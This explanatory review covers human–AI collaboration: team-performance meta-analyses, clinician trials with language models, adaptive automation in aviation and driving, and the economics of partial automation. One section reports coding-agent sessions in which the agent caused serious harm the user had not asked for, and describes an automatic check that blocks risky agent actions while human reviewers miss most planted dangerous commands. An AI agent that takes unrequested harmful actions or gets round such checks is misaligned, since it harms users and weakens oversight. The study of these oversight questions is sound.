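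A person checking a machine can add a great deal when the two use different evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) imagine a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, using different evidence. A flag from one of them means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83%.

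Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. People show it when they follow wrong advice, as many students did in the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, or when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Automation bias makes people miss good overrides, but it can't by itself make the pair less accurate than the machine. Somebody who accepts all 1,000 answers scores 90%, the same as the machine, and only bad overrides can bring the pair below that. Automation bias can, however, make the pair less accurate than the person alone, if the person would have been more accurate than the machine.

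### What the pooled experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the combined systems. The effect sizes are standardised differences (Hedges' g).

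People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. Compared with whichever partner was better alone, the combination did worse on average.

| Experiments | Combination against the better partner | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
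| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although its difference from the loss on decisions is statistically significant. The evidence is much clearer that the result depends on whether the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI alone was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Overriding the AI therefore led to a net loss of 4 correct answers per 100 reviews and a net gain of 17 per 100 birds.

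Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also be that people lean towards their own opinion whatever the task, which does a lot of harm only when the AI is better at it than they are.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because the better of two measured scores tends to be inflated by luck, particularly when the partners are about equally good. This could explain a little of the average loss, but hardly a gap of half a standard deviation where the AI was stronger. The results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average of −0.23 is little help in predicting the result at any particular hospital or bank.

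A more obvious worry is that these experiments are old. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that they predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, using an almost entirely different set of studies. It covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better partner working alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

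The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because few studies of generative AI test the AI alone. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to 0.20 but remains statistically significant. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments probably tested models that newer ones outperform.

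### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues offer a model to explain such losses. A person estimates an unknown quantity from some clues and then sees an AI system's estimate, which may rest partly on the same clues. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, so it rises with the number of clues. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows at the start, τ_H the precision of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

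An ideal person would work out which part of the AI's estimate was new and give weight only to that. Extra information could then never hurt, and the AI alone would never be best.

Real people often show correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. A doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, and so does the AI. When the AI's estimate agrees with hers, she takes this as confirmation, although the same shadow has simply counted twice. The expected squared error of such a person with the AI is

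L = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error the pair would have if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The AI alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_A). Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, τ_A is 3 and λ is 0.25. The error is then 0.50 for the person alone, 0.25 for the AI alone and 0.26 for the pair. With ideal weighting, the pair's error would be 0.245.

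As the AI improves, its information includes more of what the person knows. Less of the person's evidence is then new, but they still weight it as if all of it were. Past some level of AI ability, this mistake harms decisions more than the person's remaining private evidence helps them. The table shows where the changes occur when τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, with the AI's precision given as a multiple of the person's.

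| Overlap λ | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Never | Below 2.56 | Above 2.56 |
| 0.60 | Below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | Above 1.21 |
| 0.85 | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the person already has more than half of the AI's clues, a weak AI makes the person worse, because the harm from counting those clues twice outweighs the benefit of the new ones. When the overlap is above 0.75 (with these numbers), the AI becomes better than the person before it is good enough to help them, so the pair doesn't beat both the person alone and the AI alone at any level of AI ability.

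Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves unless people learn to use it better, but their formulas support a weaker claim. Rearranging them shows that the AI alone can beat the person and AI together only once it has more than half of the person's clues. If most of what a doctor knows comes from watching the patient walk in, and none of that reaches the AI, the doctor and AI together stay ahead however many other clues the AI collects.

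The model also covers only one kind of mistake. It leaves out the accuracy people would lose by ignoring good advice. Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a real job.

### How much of the decision is the person's?

Organisations often keep a person in charge so that somebody is responsible for the outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018) ask how much that person contributes in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They distinguish the duties a job assigns (role responsibility) from the person's actual influence on the outcome (causal responsibility), and use information theory to measure the latter.

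A simple measure of this kind is the share of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once we know the machine's output. If the person always follows the machine, no uncertainty remains and their share is zero. If they ignore the machine and its output doesn't help predict their decision, their share is 100%.

In an invented example, a person must judge whether a target is hostile, and half of all targets are. Using only their own evidence, which is separate from the machine's, they would be right 84% of the time. They also see the machine's verdict and combine it ideally with that evidence.

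| Machine alone | Person with machine | Verdicts overridden | Person's share of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69.1% | 86.0% | 28% | 85% |
| 84.1% | 90.3% | 12% | 52% |
| 93.3% | 94.9% | 3.5% | 22% |
| 97.7% | 98.0% | 0.6% | 5% |

The person has the same formal authority in every row, but their share of the decision shrinks as the machine becomes better than they are at telling hostile targets from harmless ones. Overriding the machine more often would give them more influence but lower accuracy.

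Douer and Meyer apply their model to autonomous weapons and find that people's causal responsibility is often low even when they perform major functions. They therefore call human-in-the-loop policies misleading. A person in the loop may take the legal and moral blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing.

The responsibility measure shows how much a person influences the outcome, not whether they improve it. Someone who overrode the machine by tossing a coin would score high while making the decisions worse. The measure is also an average, so a person who steps in once in ten thousand cases and prevents a massacre scores close to zero. A low score therefore shows that the person seldom affects the outcome, but it isn't enough reason to remove them.

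### Clinicians with language models

People working with language models have been tested mainly on diagnosis. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. The confidence interval for the model's lead over the unaided physicians is wide, from 2 to 30 percentage points.

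Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, studied this problem using a version of GPT-4 they had set up for collaboration. The doctor and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI compared the two assessments and commented on the differences. Seventy physicians took part, and the study used the same kind of cases and scoring as the earlier trial.

| Who answered | Average score |
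|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians first, then AI, then revision | 82% |
| AI first, then physicians | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Both workflows brought physicians close to the AI's level, but neither took them above it. The AI's lead was not statistically significant, and with only 30 of its responses scored, the trial could not show whether physicians matched the AI or fell slightly short. Everett and colleagues randomised only the order of work. Their 75% comes from the answers one group gave before seeing the AI's, so some of that group's improvement may come from looking at the case again.

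The researchers also noticed that when physicians answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to follow their answers. This makes the AI less useful as a second opinion, because its agreement is weaker evidence that the physician is right than it appears to be.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled clinical studies and found that clinicians with a model did not consistently beat the model alone. *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (MedPage Today, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a certified diagnostic model for rheumatic disease, in which physicians who used the model worked faster but were no more accurate. Models also increasingly outperform physicians. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (epocrates, 2026) reports that OpenAI's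 o1 did better than physicians on a range of difficult diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

These trials probably understate what a doctor could contribute, because they use written cases and the machine can read every word that the doctor can. In a clinic, the doctor also sees and examines the patient. The trials also overstate what the machine can do alone, since somebody else has already collected the history, chosen the tests and written up the case.

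### Can better design restore the gain?

One reply to these results is that the experiments tested poor ways for people and machines to work together. Everett and colleagues' trial gives this some support, since their physicians scored 82% to 85% with the AI, compared with 76% in the earlier trial. The comparison is only suggestive because the two trials used different physicians.

It isn't clear which part of a design matters. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found no advantage from better prompting. Physicians who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries.

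The order of work may matter more. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores, but physicians who saw the AI's output first did 8.9 percentage points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. These findings count somewhat against having clinicians commit to an opinion first to protect their independence.

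The format of the advice may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues collected 2,020 assessments from radiologists who received advice in different formats. A standard answer raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. Spitzer and colleagues still report a large overall effect of format.

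The theoretical case for training is stronger, because people can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases without practice.

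| Conditions | Combination against the better partner | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The pattern makes sense because an explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive, unless the person has learned from experience which explanations to distrust. But both positive estimates are compatible with no gain, and none of the experiments varied only the feedback. Berger and colleagues also looked at individual trials in three studies and found that people learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. That would bring the pair's accuracy closer to the AI's, but to exceed it people would have to learn where the AI is weak.

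Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in a laboratory. A radiologist who clears a scan may not find out for two years that it showed a cancer, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

Selective display means showing the AI's output only where it is likely to help. In Amin and colleagues' model, this would mean withholding a weak AI from people who already know most of what it knows. They also propose designing interfaces that separate new information from old, and training AI systems to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap with what people already know. These proposals follow from the model, but the paper doesn't test them on people. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, showing or hiding the AI's probability on the uncertain statements made no measurable difference.

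A designer would also need records of how people and the machine perform on the same cases. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that, without such records, no method of combining the two can reliably beat both, except under restrictive conditions.

A person can also supply information and leave the answer to the machine. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*, a trade-press report, describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues in which physicians' input improved language models' diagnoses of complex cases. Both the number of cases and the physicians' experience were limited.

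## Should the level change with the situation?

Some automation changes level during a job. Airline pilots usually control both direction and height themselves during take-off, hand both to the autopilot in cruise, and take one back for the descent or landing. Inagaki points out that permanently assigning each of these two functions to either the pilot or the autopilot would allow only four designs, none of them practical. Adaptive automation moves work between person and machine during operation, according to criteria such as the operator's workload, the risk, or the time left to act.

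### Extreme at every moment, partial on average

Suppose 80 of every 100 alarms in the control room sound in quiet periods and 20 in busy ones. In quiet periods, the operator mishandles 2% of alarms and the machine 5%. In busy periods, the operator is rushed and mishandles 15%, while the machine mishandles 6%.

| Policy | Alarms the machine handles | Errors per 100 alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Operator always | 0% | 4.6 |
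| Machine always | 100% | 5.2 |
| Machine in busy periods only | 20% | 2.8 |
| Machine on a random fifth of alarms | 20% | 4.7 |

The last two policies are equally automated on average, and both give either the operator or the machine full control of each alarm. But only the first gives the machine the alarms it would handle better than the operator would. The reasoning is the same as for dividing cases by difficulty, except that the better choice depends on the operator's state as well as the alarm.

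Alternating at random between the two extremes only averages their error rates. If the machine handles a share p of the alarms, there are (1 − p) × 4.6 + p × 5.2 errors per 100, which is never below 4.6.

Alternating between manual and automatic operation can work better than either alone if manual work keeps the operator in practice. Suppose 4 of the machine's 5.2 errors happen because it stops and an out-of-practice operator fails to handle the alarm correctly. If handling a random fifth of the alarms by hand cut those 4 errors to 1.5, the total would be about 3.1 errors per 100 alarms, fewer than with the operator or the machine alone. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists several studies reporting that adaptive automation maintains skills, improves performance and reduces workload.

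A policy that changes the level with the situation also needs a trigger. Inagaki describes three kinds: a defined event such as an engine failure, a measurement of the operator such as heart rate or pupil size, and a model that predicts when the operator will be overloaded. Events are the easiest to detect but are only a rough guide to workload, since an event that overwhelms one operator may hardly trouble another. Measurements fit the individual better, but a drop in performance shows up only after the operator needed help. If the control room's trigger detected half of the busy periods and wrongly flagged a tenth of the quiet ones as busy, errors would rise from 2.8 to 3.9 per 100 alarms, still fewer than under either fixed policy.

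### Varying the level and the schedule together

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied both the level of automation and the amount of time it was on in one experiment. People did a dynamic control task while monitoring a second task. They had low, intermediate or high automation for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time and worked by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

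The level of automation mattered most for performance on the main task and for situation awareness. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved their awareness but did not improve performance or reduce workload. The schedule mattered most for how hard the main task felt and how well people did the second task, and they monitored better the longer the automation was on.

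Performance was best overall at the low level and with the longest automated periods, but the low level wasn't at its best with those long periods. A designer therefore can't choose the best level and the best schedule separately. The thesis *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, which used a similar design, found the same pattern. Batch Processing was the best level overall and constant automation was the best schedule overall, but Batch Processing wasn't the best level when the automation was on all the time.

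Kaber and Endsley take their results as support for both intermediate levels and adaptive automation, but the results support intermediate levels only for awareness. Their experiment varied how long the automation was on instead of switching it on when people were overloaded, so it is closer to the random alternation in the example than to the policy that follows the workload. Any benefit from practice would probably take longer than a laboratory session to appear.

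### Should the machine wait for permission?

Somebody has to decide when to transfer control, and an overloaded operator may have no attention to spare for it. The experiments that Inagaki collects give mixed results on whether to leave the decision to the operator. Hancock and two co-authors found in 1991 that people managed resources more efficiently if they chose when to automate another task. But Harris and co-authors found in 1993 that tired people were less likely to switch automation on when they were supposed to, and in 1994 that leaving the choice to people may help less when workload changes abruptly.

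Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability to show when a machine should act without permission. In their first case, the car ahead slows sharply and the driver doesn't brake. If a computer judges the situation dangerous and then detects no braking, it either sounds a warning or brakes by itself.

Let d be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, n the probability that it correctly sees that the driver isn't braking, and r the probability that a warned driver responds in time. If the computer's two judgements fail independently, the probability of preventing the accident is d × n × r with a warning and d × n with automatic braking. Because r can't be more than 1,

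d × n ≥ d × n × r

Automatic braking therefore prevents at least as many accidents as a warning, and more if some drivers ignore the warning or respond too late. This holds even if the computer often misses danger, because its misses reduce the accidents prevented by braking and by warnings in the same proportion. The comparison assumes that the brakes work reliably once the computer triggers them.

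The inequality covers accidents prevented, not total harm. When the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one, it is equally likely to give a needless warning or a needless emergency stop. But the stop is worse, because another car may run into the back of the braking one. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this difference without putting a cost on it. If we add costs, automatic braking is better than a warning when

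p × d × (1 − r) × C_crash > (1 − p) × f × C_stop

Here p is the share of occasions without braking that are dangerous, and f is the probability that the computer mistakes a safe one for a dangerous one. C_crash is how bad a crash is, and C_stop is how much worse a needless stop is than a needless warning. The probability n drops out because it affects both sides equally.

In an invented example, a car's computer can either warn the driver or brake automatically. One occasion in 1,000 is dangerous, and the computer detects 95% of dangers but wrongly flags 1% of safe occasions. A crash costs $50,000, and a needless stop costs $500 more than a needless warning. Over 1,000 occasions, automatic braking adds about $5,000 in needless stops. Compared with warnings, it saves $14,250 in crashes if 70% of warned drivers would respond in time, but only $2,375 if 95% would. The computer should brake without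 permission if fewer than about 90% of drivers would respond in time.

The best level depends on how much time is left before a possible collision. With several seconds left, most drivers can still respond and the computer has too little evidence to be reliable, so a warning is better. With one second left, hardly anyone can respond and the computer has more evidence, so it should brake. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025) proposes a method for designing this kind of escalation. The method condenses the behaviour of a simulated driver into a simple model, then searches for a control strategy that stays safe whatever the modelled driver does. The guarantee doesn't cover real drivers who behave in ways the model doesn't include, and the paper tests the method only on a simplified driving scenario.

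The decision whether to abort a take-off is similar. If an engine fails as an aircraft accelerates along the runway, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and otherwise continue the take-off. The pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened and start to brake, and the alert may be false. Inagaki compared the expected losses and concluded that the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

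One alternative is to keep the pilot in charge and improve the display, so that it shows "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure". Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in 1999 and found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with trading authority between pilot and computer.

People may still reject a takeover that makes them safer. Inagaki and Sheridan's second case is a driver about to change lanes in front of a faster car. The computer can either block the steering or stiffen the wheel, which a determined driver can still turn. Blocking prevents more accidents when the computer is right, but when it is wrong, the driver can't make a safe lane change. In simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept blocked steering, even though the computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest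 that people more readily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that stops them from doing what they want.

### What switching costs

Suppose each change of control in the control room causes half an error on average, because the person taking over needs time to catch up. Switching with the workload prevented 1.8 errors per 100 alarms compared with leaving everything to the operator, so it still reduces errors overall with three changes per 100 alarms, but not with four. A designer can reduce the number of changes by making the system wait until the workload has clearly risen or fallen. Scallen, Hancock and Duley switched a tracking task between manual and automatic every 15, 30 or 60 seconds and found that very short cycles disrupted performance.

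Switching can also leave people unsure what the machine is doing. In Inagaki's example, a car with adaptive cruise control is following another car when a third cuts in between them. The driver may leave the braking to the system, thinking it has detected the third car, while it is still keeping its distance from the car it was already following. Adaptive systems are more prone to such surprises because their behaviour depends on conditions that an operator may misread or not know about.

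A person and a machine can also work against each other. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya accidentally put the autopilot in the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing. He knew the mode was on but didn't cancel it correctly, and he kept trying to descend. The autopilot countered his inputs as it would a disturbance, with stronger inputs of its own, so he pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. This system wasn't adaptive, but one that takes control by itself creates more occasions for the same conflict. A driver who has been reading when the car signals him to take over faces a milder version of the problem, because the handover begins before he is aware of it.

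### How much freedom do people give AI agents?

An AI coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes code, edits files and runs commands for a software developer. Until August 2026, Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, by default asked the user to approve each action, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Users could also let it act without asking and interrupt it if something looked wrong, which is closer to level 7. Developers have other controls too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews with developers that identified four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning together, watching the work and reviewing it afterwards.

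Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people switch from approving every step to watching and stepping in as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both readings are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but over 90% of turns still ran without interruption.

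The figures don't prove that experience changes people. Heavy users, who reach 750 sessions within a few months, may have wanted more automation from the start. They may also set harder tasks, on which both agent and user stop the work more often. On the hardest tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a form of adaptive automation in which the machine hands control back, although Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

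How much autonomy people allow a machine seems to depend more on the person than on the situation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how much autonomy they allowed in eleven kinds of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work for 2.1%. Most of the rest is unexplained, and some of it may come from developers who each adapt to the kind of work in their own way. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers may not have described their own habits accurately.

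Even so, some answers are hard to reconcile with a policy based on risk. About 64% of the developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who reviewed code carefully. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers. Yet 65% of all respondents wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. They seem to want the level of automation to change with the risk, but repeated approval requests don't achieve this.

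These figures describe the levels people choose, and people can choose badly. To find the safest level, researchers would have to compare the harm done in similar sessions at different levels.

### Replacing approval with an automatic check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closest to such a comparison. In auto mode, a second program checks each action and blocks risky ones. If it blocks three in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made this the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, arguing that approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

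A 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad. Anthropic therefore ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one request replaced by a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the automatic check stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Using both would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the automatic check alone.

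Anthropic sells the product, so it has a commercial interest in the results. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. The comparison also needs to count safe commands blocked by mistake, since a check that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but this figure doesn't show how many blocks were mistaken.

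Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, and unflagged sessions were left out, so these percentages don't measure how often either mode causes harm overall. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

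### When there is too much to review

A company may also reach a partial level of automation because its reviewers run out of time. Developers usually submit changes to a program as pull requests, which a colleague can review before they are merged into it. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

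Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
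| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more pull requests in total than before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with code written by agents.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares how often humans reviewed AI-written and other pull requests at 224 organisations. The typical gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their habits explain part of the difference.

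He and colleagues report evidence against a sudden drop in quality at the company they studied. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain, and developers may have used AI for the safer changes. The company also changed much else as it automated review, so we can't tell from its record whether reviewing 68% is safer than reviewing 89% or none.

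The harm also depends on which changes people review. Suppose a company makes 300 changes a month and can review only 150. Thirty of the 300 are risky, with a 10% chance of a serious defect, and the other 270 have a 1% chance. Reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the changes they review. If they pick changes at random, about 4.0 defects a month get through. If they review all the risky changes and use the remaining time on routine ones, about 3.2 get through, even though they still review half of all changes.

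## When is partial automation the cheapest choice?

A company can end up with partial automation by accident, when its reviewers can't keep up, or choose it to save money. Li and colleagues model a firm that decides how accurate an AI system to pay for. They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest choice and will remain so, mainly because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first.

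### Paying for accuracy

The firm in the model starts with a task that people do by hand, such as inspecting parts. It decides whether to build an AI system and, if so, how accurate to make it. Its total cost is

total cost = W × (1 − δ × r) + κ

W is the wage bill for doing the whole task by hand, and δ is the share of the work that a machine could do. The system saves a fraction r of that share and costs κ to build and run. Both r and κ rise with the system's accuracy.

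The cost κ rises ever more steeply because AI systems follow scaling laws: they improve predictably with more data, computation and model size, but by less and less. To measure this, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. In a task with two categories, moving from a small set-up to a medium one with four times the data and a hundred times the training computation raised r from 80% to 91%. With 500 categories, the same move raised r from 35% to 75%.

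To convert accuracy into working time, they use entropy, a measure of the uncertainty that a decision has to remove. If a part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, its entropy is about 0.7. An AI system removes some of this uncertainty, and its cross-entropy loss, a standard score in machine learning, measures how much remains. Workers make mistakes too, so their usual error rate sets the loss that the task requires. The fraction of work saved is then

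r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is the system's loss and H_req is the required loss. Once the system reaches the required loss, r is 1 and stays there. Below that point, each reduction in loss saves the same amount of wages but costs more than the one before. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Partial automation** is cheapest if the cost of a further reduction in loss catches up with the wages it saves before the system reaches the required accuracy, and the total saving at that point exceeds the cost of the system.
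- **Full automation** is cheapest if each reduction up to the required accuracy saves at least as much as it costs, and the total saving covers the fixed costs too.
- **No automation** is cheapest if the system would cost more than it saves at every level of accuracy.

In an invented example, a factory spends $6 million over five years on people who sort sound parts from faulty ones. Guessing gives a loss of 0.7, and the required loss is 0.1. A system costs $1 million to set up, plus $0.4 million divided by its loss. The table gives costs in millions of dollars.

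| System's loss | Work saved | Wages still paid | Cost of system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0% | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.40 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.15 | 92% | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each reduction of 0.01 in loss saves $100,000 in wages. That reduction costs about $25,000 when the loss is 0.40, $100,000 at 0.20 and $400,000 at 0.10, so the factory should stop reducing the loss at 0.20. But if the set-up cost were $3.5 million instead of $1 million, the best system would bring the total cost to $6.5 million, and the factory should keep sorting by hand, which would be cheaper.

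### What the calibration found

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 American occupations. To estimate the required accuracy, they asked 3,778 people in 2023 how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. The respondents were members of an online survey panel who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. Li and colleagues call them domain experts. Each task received about ten answers. The researchers used GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements each task involves and how many categories each judgement has, and five researchers checked the estimates.

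If every firm has to build its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for this visual work, with 8.4 percentage points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. The other 89.2% stays manual, largely because engineering alone costs about $3.5 million over a system's five-year life. Few firms do enough of any one visual task to recover that cost, and over 99.99% of firms automate nothing.

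The results change greatly when firms share systems. If one system served everyone in the economy who does the same task, automation would be worthwhile for 99.6% of the pay, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points. Sharing only within narrow industry groups would bring the total to 96.7%. The systems that remain partial at that scale save an average of 93.4% of the visual work.

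When industry groups share systems, visual tasks with many categories tend to stay partly manual, as two occupations show. Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on visual tasks, most with ten categories or fewer, and the model fully automates nearly all of that time. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with over 250 categories each, and the model automates less than half of that time, only through partial automation.

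### Does the middle last?

Partial automation is cheapest only when a system has a small number of users. In the factory example with the $3.5 million set-up cost, a single factory should not automate. If two identical factories share a system and running costs are negligible, the cheapest system saves 93% of the work. If four share one, full automation is cheapest, at about $1.9 million per factory instead of $6 million. Li and colleagues describe partial automation as "not merely a transitional phase", but their results support this only if firms keep building systems separately.

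Falling prices have a similar effect. In their calibration, Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing on graphics chips (GPUs) falls by about 18% a year, but they use this only to cost a system over its lifetime. Suppose the factory's whole cost of accuracy fell at that rate while the set-up cost stayed at $3.5 million. A factory deciding after one year would still sort by hand. After two years it would choose a system that saves 89% of the work, and after seven years it would automate fully. This timeline is probably too fast, because people also have to label the training data, and their wages don't fall with the price of chips.

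The calibration covers only computer vision. Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to language models, which also show diminishing returns. But they point out that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic already sell access to shared language models, and sharing made full automation cheapest for vision. The firm-level result may therefore be less relevant to language work than the result with sharing. We can also infer little about the economy as a whole from the vision results, since even with economy-wide sharing, automation is worthwhile only for work that accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

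Some of the cost estimates are weak. The $3.5 million comes from a single IBM project on time-series forecasting, which is not a vision task. The paper also lists a chip's speed as 4 trillion operations an hour, but a chip with the stated rating performs about that many a second. Neither speed reproduces the paper's training price. If training is cheaper than the model assumes, some of the tasks it leaves partly automated should be fully automated.

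### The cheapest level and the safest

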